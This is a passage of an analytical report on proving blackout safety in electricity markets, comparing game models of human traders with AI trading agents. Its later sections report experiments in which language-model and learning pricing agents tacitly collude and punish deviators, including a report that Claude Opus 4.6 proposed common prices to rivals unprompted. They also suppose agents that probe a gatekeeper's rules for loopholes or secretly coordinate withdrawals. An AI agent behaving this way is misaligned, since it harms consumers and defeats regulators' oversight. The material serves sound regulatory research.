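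The backup controller also has to cover the time before detection. With 200 MW of independent backup, the operator of the four-unit grid would not need the firm's promise. Rules therefore save money only to the extent that the operator trusts them and holds less backup. Holding 100 MW instead and relying on the firm to offer at least three units would save $3.7–6 million a year at New England's recent capacity prices. But if the firm secretly offered only two, the risk would be 0.25 per cent.

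### Game theory at the design stage

The 195 MW contract and the $1.35 million fine both came from calculating what the firm would gain from each of its options. Rules can keep that calculation out of the certificate that the gatekeeper checks every hour, but someone still has to do it when designing the rules, and again when fuel costs, ownership or the available tricks change.

Moving the calculation gives designers months to do it, lets outsiders criticise it, and allows a generous margin that can absorb some errors. If the regulator required the four-unit firm to sell 300 MW in advance instead of 195, the firm could buy back 100 MW elsewhere and would still do best by offering everything. A controller that had to predict the firm's offer every hour would have no such margin. But the safety case still needs the argument about incentives, and JPMorgan's bids show how that argument can fail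 when a protective rule gives traders a strategy that its designers never considered.

Direct control avoids more of the problem. CAISO already adjusts the output of some plants remotely when it buys balancing services from them. If an operator could start and run all four of the firm's units itself, the firm's bidding incentives would no longer affect the next hour's supply, though they would still affect whether the firm maintained the units properly or kept them open.

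Software may allow similar control over AI agents. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) proposes agreements that such agents cannot break. The agreements are built from reusable modules whose guarantees hold under stated conditions. Anyone who combines the modules must preserve those conditions and may need additional proofs. Such a contract could stop a bidding agent from offering less than the agreed quantity, but it could not stop the plant's owner from turning off the boiler.

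## How well game models predict human traders

A regulator who sets a fine by calculating what a firm would gain from withholding assumes the firm does roughly the same calculation. Economists have tested this assumption in electricity markets, where the data are unusually good. They can estimate each plant's running cost, and public records often show what it produced each hour, so they can compare what sellers did with what would have earned them the most. Game models predict average prices well. They are less accurate for individual firms and for the hours when supply is tightest, which matter most to a proof about blackouts.

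### A forecast made before the crisis

Borenstein and Bushnell (1999) published a forecast in *An Empirical Analysis of the Potential for Market Power in California's Electricity* about a year before prices rose sharply. They simulated the large generating firms as Cournot players and the small producers as price takers. They found potential for significant market power when demand was high.

Their *Supplemental Materials* show how sharply this depended on demand. In one case, they assumed that customers would use 1 per cent less power when the price rose by 10 per cent. Under that assumption, the Cournot price in June's peak hour was $419.95 per MWh, compared with a competitive price of $30.44. In the hour with the month's 150th-highest demand, the two prices were little more than a dollar apart.

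The forecast was right about the link with demand. Borenstein and colleagues studied the market's first years and found the largest departures from competitive prices between July and September. The forecast was less accurate about the season, since it had singled out autumn and early winter, when hydropower is scarcest relative to demand. It also assumed that the utilities still owned their old plants, most of which they had sold by the time the crisis began, so comparing the forecast with events is not a clean test of the Cournot model.

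The forecast could not have included Fat Boy, Death Star or Ricochet. A Cournot player decides only how much to produce, whereas these schemes depended on what traders wrote in their schedules and where they sent their power. In an earlier version of the paper, Borenstein and Bushnell warned that congestion on Path 15, the main north–south line within California, would increase market power in the north. But that warning concerned lines that were really full, and Enron collected congestion payments without moving any power. The model also represented buyers with a demand curve, so it could not represent PG&E's decision to leave thousands of megawatts to the real-time market. A regulator could have used the forecast to decide which hours to watch, but an operator who used it as a complete list of what traders might do would have missed the practices that troubled CAISO most.

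### California's prices from 1998 to 2000

Puller, in *Pricing and Firm Conduct in California's Deregulated Electricity Market* (2007), tested the Cournot model against sellers' actual behavior. He looked at the hour from 5 to 6 p.m. each day between April 1998 and November 2000. Plants have had time to start by then, which largely avoids Harvey and Hogan's objection about inflexible plants. For each day, he estimated how much power the fringe would supply at each price and then calculated three prices for the five large firms: the competitive price, the Cournot price and the price they would have set as a single monopolist.

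On average, actual prices were $16.22 above the competitive price and $52.03 below the monopoly price. They were only $3.28 above the Cournot price, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The Cournot model also explains much of the rise in 2000. The large firms' average margin over running cost rose from about $11 in 1998–99 to $74 in the second half of 2000. In the earlier period, a 1 per cent price rise would have reduced the five firms' sales by about 2.4 per cent, because other producers would have sold more. By 2000, with less hydropower and hotter weather, the same price rise would have reduced their sales by only 0.7 per cent. A Cournot player raises its price in response to such a change even though its goal is still to maximise profit. The result supports the case for modelling payoffs instead of extrapolating past behaviour.

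The average is close, but the model was far off in the months that mattered most, June to August 2000, when prices were about $43 above the Cournot price. The average gap over the whole period was $3.28, so prices in the other months must have averaged about a dollar below the Cournot price. The Cournot price is also the highest that the usual one-shot equilibrium models allow, so that summer's prices were higher than any of those models could predict.

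To test whether the firms were colluding, Puller estimated a number for each that is 0 if the firm ignores its effect on the price, 1 if it behaves as a Cournot player and 5 if it acts as part of a five-firm cartel. From June to November 2000, the estimates were close to 1 for three firms, 1.46 for Southern and 2.39 for Dynegy. Dynegy's figure is doubtful because the production data covered only about two-thirds of its capacity. Missing information on forward contracts probably made all the firms look more competitive than they were. *Changing Conduct with Changing Demand*, a paper published by the consultancy The Brattle Group, argues that California's suppliers did coordinate in 2000.

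Puller concluded that prices were far below what a successful cartel would have charged, but that several kinds of behaviour could explain them, including a mixture of strategies that were not in equilibrium. He thought it would be problematic to use his method to establish an antitrust violation. Using it for a safety certificate would be harder, because the method would have to predict the firms' conduct before they acted.

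### Three markets and their supply obligations

California was an easy case for a model that ignores long-term contracts, because its generators had almost none in 1999. *Vertical Arrangements, Market Structure, and Competition* (Bushnell, Mansur and Saravia, 2007) compares California in the summer of that year with two eastern markets, New England and the market covering Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Maryland (PJM). Many eastern generators had to supply retail customers at fixed prices, an obligation that works like a forward sale.

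For each hour, the researchers calculated a competitive price and a Cournot price, with and without these obligations. The table shows average prices per MWh for weekday hours between 11 a.m. and 8 p.m.:

| Market | Actual | Cournot with obligations | Competitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $43 | $45 | $35 |
| New England | $55 | $55 | $42 |
| PJM | $97 | $87 | $35 |

Without the obligations, the model would have failed badly, with the Cournot price in PJM reaching the $1,000 cap in most hours. Some New England firms had promised customers more than they produced, which gave them a reason to push prices down. In the low-demand hours of September, both the Cournot price and the actual price there were typically below the competitive price, which few ordinary engineering assumptions would have predicted.

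A verifier with good data on contracts could therefore predict average prices well. But firms also choose their contracts. Bushnell and colleagues picked the summer of 1999 partly because firms had inherited their obligations from the restructuring and the terms were public. They calculated that each of the largest PJM firms would have earned more with a slightly smaller obligation. A model that treated the 1999 obligations as permanent could have underestimated prices by more and more as firms shed them.

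The fit was also looser than the averages suggest. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match in every hour, the Cournot model scored 0.94 in California, 0.82 in New England and 0.78 in PJM. The scale is lenient because it compares errors with the size of prices, not with how much prices vary. The competitive model, which was $8 too low in California's busy hours, still scored 0.92 there. In PJM, actual prices rose above even the Cournot price when demand was highest. Prices outside the predicted range don't necessarily show that firms behaved differently than the model assumes, since the researchers could not see which plants were out of order in a given hour. A gatekeeper might have better information about outages, but its model would need to be right in the hours when prices fall outside that range.

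### Skilled and unskilled bidders in Texas

A model can predict the average price correctly but be wrong about every firm if the errors cancel. Hortaçsu and Puller (2008), in *Understanding strategic bidding in multi-unit auctions*, examined individual firms in Texas, using offers made between September 2001 and January 2003. Most power in Texas was traded under private contracts. The grid operator ran an auction for the remaining 2 to 5 per cent, in which firms offered to produce more or less than planned. Hortaçsu and Puller used each firm's offers and running costs to estimate its contracts and calculate the offers that would have earned it the most, given its rivals' offers.

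They then scored each firm on a scale from 0 per cent, for staying out of the auction, to 100 per cent, for making the best possible offers.

| Firm | Score | Average profit missed per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Reliant | 79% | $911 |
| City of Bryan | 45% | $267 |
| TXU | 39% | $1,916 |
| Calpine | 37% | $1,394 |
| Guadalupe Power Partners | 6% | $2,240 |
| Extex Laporte | −81% | $2,727 |

Reliant, which had taken plants off the market in California in June 2000, came closest to the game-theoretic ideal. Most smaller firms asked far too much for extra power and offered to pay far too little to reduce their output, so they traded much less than was profitable. Extex Laporte would have done better by not trading at all.

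Choosing the best reply to rivals' offers from three days earlier would have earned the average firm $1,193 an hour out of a possible $1,204, so bad luck does not explain these scores. Hortaçsu and Puller think that a small firm has little reason to pay for a skilled trading desk when the auction involves so little money. They also found that small firms improved by about 10 per cent a year, so a model fitted to their early mistakes would slowly go out of date.

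Unskilled traders can make a grid less safe by offering too little power. In Texas, small firms offered less extra power at a given price than an equilibrium model would have predicted, so a proof about reserves that relied on such a model could overstate the power available. Their poorly chosen offers also caused more waste than market power did. However, the study left out the 26 per cent of periods when transmission lines were congested, and an operator willing to pay more might still have obtained some of the missing power.

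Hortaçsu, Luco and colleagues (2019), in *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?*, replaced the equilibrium model with one that allows for different levels of skill. Level-0 firms don't think strategically. Level-1 firms choose the best reply to rivals they assume are all level 0, and firms at each higher level reply to a mixture of the levels below. They found that larger firms had higher levels and that managers' education had a smaller effect than firm size. Their slides for the paper compare traders at two firms. The trader at a company with about 18,000 MW of plant had worked in energy trading and gas, while the trader at a municipal utility with about 500 MW had spent 22 years in system operations and two on a trading desk.

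Hortaçsu and colleagues also tested the model on a two-month outage at a nuclear plant during the study period, which made supply tighter and gave the other sellers more influence over the price. They fitted the model to the remaining months and used it to predict profits during the outage. It predicted profits more accurately than a model in which every firm makes its best response. Only the high-level firms recognised that the outage had strengthened their position.

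This approach helps a verifier by giving a single prediction where an equilibrium model may give many, and a computer can find that prediction by working up through the levels. But someone has to estimate each firm's level from its past offers, and the level can change when the firm hires a new trader or a more capable rival takes it over. In the researchers' simulations, production costs fell when a large, skilled firm bought a small, unskilled one, but rose when it bought a medium-sized one, because the added market power then outweighed the added skill.

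### A model that stopped working in England and Wales

A game model that passes a test can also fail it a year later. *Market Power In The England And Wales Wholesale Electricity Market 1995-2000* (Sweeting, 2007) studied a market in which the largest firms were losing their dominance. One-shot models predict that this would reduce market power, but generators exercised considerable market power in the late 1990s. From the beginning of 1997, the two largest generators could each have made more money by producing more, given what the others were offering.

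The change was fairly sudden. In an earlier version, Sweeting (2004) found that the one-shot equilibrium fitted behaviour in 1995 and 1996 if contracts covered most of the firms' output. After late 1996, behaviour instead fitted tacit collusion, which is cooperation without an agreement, as when the two firms with two units each took turns withholding.

The small firms in Texas also sold too little to maximise profit, because they lacked skill. That explanation is less convincing for the two largest generators in England and Wales, especially as their earlier behaviour had fitted the model. Still, an operator who saw only that a firm was producing less than its best response could not tell whether the firm lacked skill or was colluding. Training or a better trading desk would correct only the lack of skill.

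A repeated-game model would have allowed for the change, but also for many other outcomes, including those of 1995 and 1996, so the operator could not have used it to predict when the firms would switch. The England and Wales case matters for a certificate because two years of accurate predictions did not guarantee that the firms would keep the same strategy in the third.

### Average prices and rare failures

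Most of these studies measure how closely a model matches average prices or typical offers. None measures the probability of a rare failure, and their methods tend to remove the most extreme hours. When estimating the firms' conduct, Puller excluded the days when the price hit the cap. Bushnell and colleagues warn against applying their results outside the summer they studied, which came a year before California's crisis. These choices were reasonable for studying competition, but a proof about blackouts depends on the hours they left out.

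In the grid with the four-unit firm, a test of average prices as precise as Puller's would probably miss the withholding that broke the guarantee. When the firm offers all four units, the average price is about $40 and the blackout risk is 0.048 per cent. If it withholds two units in 0.6 per cent of hours, or about one hour a week, the average price rises by roughly $4 and the risk rises to 0.106 per cent, just over the limit of 0.1. Puller's comparison used more than two years of daily data and still had a margin of error of almost $5, which is larger than that price rise.

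Economists also simplify breakdowns in a way that works for estimating prices but not blackout risk. Bushnell and colleagues treated a plant that fails 5 per cent of the time as one that always runs at 95 per cent of its capacity. They report that this made little difference to their competitive prices. The same method would give the four-unit firm 380 MW in every hour when it offers all its units, so the blackout risk would appear to be zero. If the firm offered two units, the method would give 190 MW, which is 10 MW too little in every hour, so the risk would appear to be 100 per cent when it is actually 9.75 per cent. A verifier could put the random failures back in, but a good match with past prices would not show that the resulting blackout probabilities were right.

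Direct evidence about rare failures takes a long time to collect. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the risk of a blackout is below one in 10,000 an hour, an operator would need about 30,000 hours without one, or nearly three and a half years, even if each hour were independent of the last. Traders would also have to behave the same way throughout, and in England and Wales they did so for about two years.

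### Upper limits on the gain from withholding

Defenders of game models can concede that a model predicts behaviour badly and still argue that it may give a sound upper limit on what traders could gain by withholding. A regulator who knows that limit can set a penalty above it.

The monopoly price is a safer upper limit than the equilibrium price, which sellers exceeded in California in the summer of 2000. It assumes that the large firms act as a single seller, and even that summer, actual prices stayed far below it. But in 2000, the monopoly price reached the cap on 112 of the days Puller studied, so it often gives customers no stronger guarantee about their bills than the cap does.

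A crude upper limit on a firm's profit can be enough to set a fine that deters withholding. When the four-unit firm withholds at least one unit, it has at most 300 MW to sell, at a margin of at most $720 per megawatt-hour, so it can't make more than $216,000 in the hour, however skilled it is and whatever its rivals offer. If the regulator catches one case in ten, a fine based on this limit would have to exceed $2.16 million for each hour of withholding, compared with $1.35 million for a fine based on the firm's expected profits. With the higher fine, the proof of deterrence doesn't depend on predicting how the rivals will play.

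The limit still has to include every source of profit, including sales above the cap and trading in gas. If an affiliate of the four-unit firm had bought 100 MW in advance at $30, a shortage would earn the group another $72,000, and the fine would have to rise by $720,000. A rival that gains from the high price might also pay the firm to withhold. These are the hidden positions that caused problems for the equilibrium models, but here the verifier needs only an upper bound on their size.

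A fine deters a firm only if the firm notices that withholding is less profitable than offering everything, and the Texas scores suggest how large the difference must be. In the example of two firms with two units each, a fine of $900,000 per blackout made offering everything the best choice, but by only $415 an hour when the rival also offered everything. Several Texas firms missed out on more than $2,000 an hour on average. Making withholding at least $3,000 an hour worse than offering everything would require a fine of about $1.28 million. Even that margin is based on averages from one small auction, and a firm could make a bigger mistake in any single hour.

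For small firms, it may be simpler not to model their payoffs and to hold enough backup to replace whatever they fail to offer. Covering any one of them would take little backup, but most of the small firms in Texas erred in the same direction, so the backup would have to cover many of them at once.

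## Whether AI agents can be modelled as the same kind of player

In 2002, small firms in Texas had little reason to pay for a skilled trading desk. Similar firms can now buy trading software instead. If the software replaces clumsy bids with bids closer to a best response, game models should describe small firms better. But experiments since 2020 suggest that learning software can also settle on high prices that one-shot equilibrium models do not predict, and that whether this happens can depend on how a firm sets up its agent. AI agents also create problems that human traders don't, such as many copies of one model making the same mistake in the same hour.

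### Algorithms in European electricity trading

ACER, the EU agency that coordinates national energy regulators, reports in its *REMIT Quarterly* (2026) that automated systems' share of the volume traded on EPEX, one of Europe's largest power exchanges, rose from 44 per cent in 2020 to 70 per cent in 2024. Daily transactions in wholesale energy rose from one million in 2015 to over 30 million in 2025.

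These figures don't show how much of the trading involves AI. EU law counts trading as algorithmic if a program decides the timing, price or quantity of orders with little or no human intervention. This covers both a script that splits a large order into small ones and an agent that learns its own strategy.

The EU's revised market-integrity rules, in force since May 2024, require firms that trade by algorithm to test and monitor their systems, set limits that stop erroneous orders and plan for failures. Firms must also notify their regulator that they trade this way, and the regulator can ask them to describe their strategies. By early 2026, only 671 of 21,169 registered firms had given this notice. Many registered firms trade rarely, and only 2,812 were active on organised marketplaces in the first quarter, but ACER considers the number of notifications too low for the amount of algorithmic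 trading its analysts see. From 29 October 2027, transaction reports must include a code identifying the algorithm behind each order, but two firms could run the same underlying model under different codes.

ACER (2026) reports that 73 per cent of 70 voters at a workshop in June agreed that algorithmic trading calls for more automated surveillance, including the use of AI. The EU's 2024 revision of its rules does not apply in Britain because it came after Brexit, so Ofgem relies on the older ban on manipulation. FERC's ban also covers trades made by software, but FERC must show that someone acted intentionally or recklessly, which is difficult if an agent found the strategy by itself.

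In 2024, Spain's regulator penalised three firms after finding that they had used trading bots to send the Spanish intraday exchange large numbers of orders, most of them allegedly not genuine. The firms could appeal the decisions. The aim was to slow the exchange's computers while they formed the order queue, so that the firms' real offers would be first in line when extra capacity to France became available. People designed the scheme and used the bots for speed. A gatekeeper would need to withstand a similar flood of offers, which could make its proof search run out of time and force it to hand over to the backup controller, even if every power plant was working.

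### Learning algorithms and the objection about training time

In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues published the experiment that started most of the research on pricing by AI. They used Q-learning, in which a program estimates what each price will eventually earn in each situation. The program usually picks the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tries another at random, and updates its estimates from the result. Programs that learned separately, with no instruction to collude and no way to communicate, came to charge more than the competitive price. When one program cut its price, the other responded with low prices for several periods, then gradually returned to the old level. The threat of a similar response kept each firm to the arrangement in the example of two firms taking turns to withhold a unit.

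Critics replied that such programs need a long and costly training period and that competitors can easily exploit them. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, add evidence that high prices are not the usual result for other learning algorithms. They tested every pairing of seven such algorithms for ten million periods in a market where the cheaper seller gets all the customers. In 25 of the 28 pairings, prices ended near the competitive level. Pairs that could learn only from their own profits took a median of 600,000 periods to settle, or almost six years in a market that runs every five minutes. A firm could shorten this by training its program in a simulation first, but the simulation would have to resemble the real market.

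### Language models that set prices

Language models don't need most of this training because their developers have already trained them on large amounts of text. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, let two such models set the prices of competing sellers. After each period, each agent received both prices and its own sales figures, but not the formula relating demand to price. Its instructions, written in everyday language, were to maximise long-run profit, and they did not mention collusion, price wars or that its rival was also a computer. The agents quickly reached prices well above the one-shot Nash equilibrium.

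Small changes in the instructions affected prices and profits. When one version repeated that the agent should focus on long-run profit, the two sellers earned nearly as much as a single monopolist. When another mentioned that a lower price could increase sales, prices were lower but still above the competitive level. In later versions of the study, Fish and colleagues obtained similar results with noisy demand, with different algorithms competing, with the newer model GPT-5.2 and in first-price auctions, where each winner is paid or pays its own bid. The exact price therefore depends on the prompt, but this sensitivity does not account for the general result.

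It is less clear how well the result survives when sellers differ. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested this with agents based on the open-source model DeepSeek-R1. A "patient" agent's instructions told it to maximise profit over a long period:

| Competing sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
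| Two agents with unequal data on past prices | 7% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences in goals and data weakened coordination, but a difference in model size did not, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) describes a market with five buyers and five sellers, all language models. It reports that the sellers colluded more when they could talk to each other, and that groups with different models were not always less prone to collude.

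The fall in prices with five sellers is encouraging for large markets. But when electricity supply is tight, only a few owners may have spare capacity, so a region with twenty sellers can behave like one with three.

### One model, two results

Bichler and colleagues found that the same language model could set competitive or near-monopoly prices, depending on its set-up. In the first set-up, the agent saw the full recent history, including its rival's prices, and chose a new price every period. In the second, it saw only a summary of its own results. Every 25 periods it produced a probability distribution over prices, and ordinary software drew the prices from it. Consumers kept 15 per cent of the total gains from trade when two agents with the first set-up competed, and 95 per cent when both had the second.

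To find the cause of the difference, they changed one feature at a time in a market where the products were not identical. Asking for a probability distribution instead of a single price had little effect. Hiding the rival's price, or replacing the full history with a summary, roughly halved the rise above the competitive level. They ran each version five times and warn that the size of the effect varied widely between runs.

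These results are a problem for an equilibrium model. The two set-ups had the same payoffs, so a model built from payoffs alone would have made the same prediction for both. Repeated games already allow many equilibria, and here a technical choice about the agent's input seems to have determined whether prices were high or low. A regulator who knew a generator's costs, contracts and fuel prices would still need to know what information its agent received.

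Hiding rivals' prices does not reliably prevent high prices. In one run, an agent that could not see its rival's price learned from its own sales that high prices were still profitable, because its rival kept returning to a high price. The agent undercut its rival most of the time and earned 71 per cent of the industry's profit. In another run, three agents that all used the first set-up repeatedly cut and restored their prices, whereas four such agents settled at the maximum price from period 74 onwards. Each result comes from a single run of 300 periods, so the results show that such patterns are possible but not how common they are.

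An agent may also violate the weaker assumption that traders have no regret. Bichler and colleagues fitted a short formula to the second set-up. Under this formula, the agent favours prices that have recently been profitable, keeps much of its previous plan and tries higher prices cautiously. In simulations, the formula reproduced the agent's final price better than the alternatives did. But an opponent could choose a sequence of prices that makes the formula's regret grow without limit. A bound that holds for traders with no regret might therefore not cover an agent like this, even one that earned good profits in every test.

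### Learning agents in a simulated grid

All of these markets are much simpler than an electricity market, where lines have limits and no plant can serve every customer. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (Seredyński and Tsaousoglou, 2026) simulated a grid with seven locations and four generators. Each generator's agent chose one number, which set how steeply its asking price rose with output. After each auction, the agent saw its own output and profit and the price at every location, but not its rivals' bids. The agents trained over 100,000 auctions in each of 18 versions of the market, which differed in demand, costs and line limits.

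Prices rose furthest above the competitive level when the lines were limited, but a high price alone does not show that agents are coordinating. A generator behind a full line may be able to charge a high price however its rivals behave. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou therefore picked three suspicious cases and applied three tests:

- They forced one agent to take the most profitable action for the moment and checked whether the others lowered their bids for a while, then returned to their old ones.
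- They retrained the agents with almost no memory and little interest in future profits, and repeated the first test.
- They let each agent in turn switch to its best response, to see whether this paid at first but eventually left the agents worse off.

Two cases, both with low demand, passed all three tests for tacit collusion. In the third case, prices were also high, but the agents did not punish the one that deviated, so ordinary market power is a better explanation. The second test had mixed results even in the first two cases. Without memory, the agents stopped punishing deviations, but their bids did not consistently fall. Much of the high price therefore seems to come from the line limits, with coordination adding to it.

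The agents' training makes this weaker evidence about independent competitors. During training, the programs that evaluated the agents' actions could use joint information about the whole market, which rival companies would not normally share. Demand and costs also never changed within a case, which probably made it easier for the agents to settle into a pattern. But the study does include the limited line, a real feature of electricity markets that most pricing experiments leave out.

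It provides little evidence about blackouts. The four generators could produce 157 MW together, and demand never exceeded 96 MW. The agents could raise their offers but could not declare a false outage or switch a plant off. Like Gas North's high offer, their bids could affect customers' bills but not the capacity available. The relevant experiment for a specification about supply would let agents choose how much capacity to offer when supply is tight.

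### Speed, shared errors and unknown goals

Traders in California adopted and dropped a strategy within days, and software can do this within hours. In one run by Bichler and colleagues, a language model faced a simple program that raised its price after a sale and lowered it after failing to sell. The model matched the program's price from the third period onwards, and by the twenty-first both had reached the maximum. In a five-minute electricity market, 21 periods would take an hour and 45 minutes. A runtime monitor that compared daily averages would detect the change only after it was complete.

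Copies of one model can also make errors at the same time. In the grid with the four-unit firm, 26 batteries of 10 MW were enough backup even if the firm offered nothing. That calculation assumed that each battery failed 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others, which gives a blackout risk of about 0.02 per cent. Now suppose copies of one AI model run all 26 batteries, and in one hour in 1,000 the model misreads the market and every copy empties its battery too early. The risk rises to about 0.12 per cent, above the limit of 0.1 per cent. This problem could not be detected from any single battery's record, because each battery's failure rate would rise only from 5 to about 5.1 per cent.

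Adding batteries with the same software would not bring the risk below the limit. If AI models' errors were independent, dividing 39 batteries equally among three models would reduce the risk enough, because 26 batteries would remain when one model failed. A reserve rule would then have to count models as well as machines and owners. But models from different developers may share training data and make similar mistakes, so a modeller would need evidence that their errors are independent.

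Another difficulty is that the owner may not know what the agent is trying to achieve. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) concludes that reasoning models' tendency to collude largely overrides what firms ask for in their prompts. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) cites a report by the company Andon Labs that Claude Opus 4.6, in a simulated business, proposed common prices to rival agents on its own initiative.

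Uncertainty about goals also weakens fines. The fine of $1.35 million an hour for the four-unit firm deters withholding only if whoever chooses the offer takes the fine into account. If the firm trains its agent on trading profits and pays fines from another budget, the agent may never learn that withholding is costly. A human trader paid by bonus may have a similar incentive, but the firm can warn the trader that it will dismiss anyone who breaks the rule. A regulator could check whether an AI agent's training signal includes the fine, but this would not prove that the agent had learned to respond to it.

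An agent might also read the gatekeeper's published rules and search for offers that satisfy them but still cause a shortage. JPMorgan's traders learned to predict CAISO's software by sending it test bids, and an AI agent could try many more such bids in a simulation. Keeping the rules secret would give little protection against such probing. None of the pricing experiments included a gatekeeper, so the evidence for this risk is indirect. A worst-case proof covers traders who know the controller's policy, so an agent's knowledge of the rules does not weaken the proof unless the agent finds an action missing from the model.

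Several agents might find such an action together. Suppose a proof assumes that only one owner will withdraw capacity at a time, because the owners' agents have no way to communicate. If the agents found a way to exchange messages, for instance through an online service they all use, they could withdraw capacity in the same hour. A model that listed only what each agent could do alone would omit this.

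### Testing and certifying an agent

A verifier can also run experiments on AI agents that it could not run on human traders, such as those at Enron. It can copy an agent, return it to an earlier moment and change one thing. Fish and colleagues did this to find out why prices stayed high. They reset an experiment, replaced an agent's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars, and let it continue. The agent then set much higher prices than it had without the change.

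Written reasoning is still a poor basis for a certificate. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* concludes that it cannot be relied on to detect collusion. This is compatible with the finding that a passage about price wars can raise prices, because agents may sometimes raise prices without writing about them. Access to the code does not solve the problem either. The program around a language model may be readable, but the model itself is a vast set of numbers, and even its developer cannot fully explain how they affect a particular bid.

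The alternative is to test behaviour. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that an agent withholds capacity in fewer than one hour in 1,000 takes about 3,000 independent hours without a single case. That would mean four months of continuous observation for a human trader, whereas many copies of an AI agent could work through the hours in simulation at the same time. The result would apply only to markets like the simulated one, and the hours would have to include the rare shortages in which withholding is profitable.

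The number of situations to test grows quickly. Bichler and colleagues recommend varying whether agents see rivals' prices, how much history they receive and in what form, how they express their decisions and how often they update them. Two settings for each of these five features would give 32 versions of one agent. The agents would also have to be tested together, since high prices can depend on how they respond to one another. Twenty firms with one agent each form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

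A regulator could run the first test by Seredyński and Tsaousoglou on real trading agents before allowing them into a market. In the example of two firms with two units each, it would place copies of both agents in a simulation and force one to offer everything when it would normally withhold. If the other responded by offering everything for a few hours and then went back to taking turns, the regulator would have evidence that the agents were coordinating without an agreement. The firms would have to hand over working copies of their agents, including their prompts and memory, and resubmit them after an update, because a new version of a popular model could change the behaviour of many traders overnight.

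Certification is easier if it covers only a limit on the agent's offers, like the unbreakable contracts proposed for AI agents, and not the agent's strategy. A verifier could prove that a small program between the model and the market enforces the limit, without understanding the model. Such a limit would be difficult to impose on a human trader, who could get around the program by telephone. The EU's rules require tests and risk controls, but not proof that a limit is enforced.

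### Agents built to cooperate

The argument for modelling agents as players is weakest when one organisation builds them to pursue a common goal. Oxford's SAGEflex project, for example, aims to coordinate electric cars, heat pumps and batteries, because small changes in when they use power could together provide as much flexibility as several large power plants. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* describes plans to create a series of test problems, build a platform for training and comparing learning agents, and extend that platform to ARIA's gatekeeper workflow. By 2026, the team had published a method for coordinating large numbers of devices while keeping within the network's limits. When ARIA changed the programme's direction, it explained that it had also widened the aims of its general toolkit to include multi-agent systems that people can audit.

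In such a project, the designers choose every agent's objective and can inspect the software. A verifier can treat all the agents as parts of one controller, without working out what each would gain by defecting. The remaining danger is that agents with the same aim get in one another's way. Hammond and colleagues (2025) call this miscoordination and distinguish it from conflict and from collusion, in which agents cooperate in ways that people don't want. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) summarises their classification.

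The fleet of 50,000 car chargers, each drawing 7 kW, shows how miscoordination could arise. If each car needs one hour of charging between midnight and 6 a.m., and the agents spread the cars evenly, the fleet draws about 58 MW. If every agent picks the cheapest hour, it draws 350 MW. This can happen without any agent being selfish, if they all respond to the same price in the same way. The designers could prevent it by training the agents together and proving a limit on the fleet's total draw.

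Suppose two rival companies each run half of the chargers, and the local network can carry 100 MW for them. The companies may now keep their software secret, and their agents may compete for the cheapest hours or learn to coordinate against the network operator. Certifying that each company's chargers will never draw more than 60 MW would not protect the network, because together they could draw 120 MW. If the operator limits each company to 50 MW and a verified program at each company enforces the limit, the network is protected whatever the agents do. The proof of this would remain valid if either company replaced its model or changed its agents' goals. But a guarantee about what drivers pay would still depend on how the two companies' agents set their prices.
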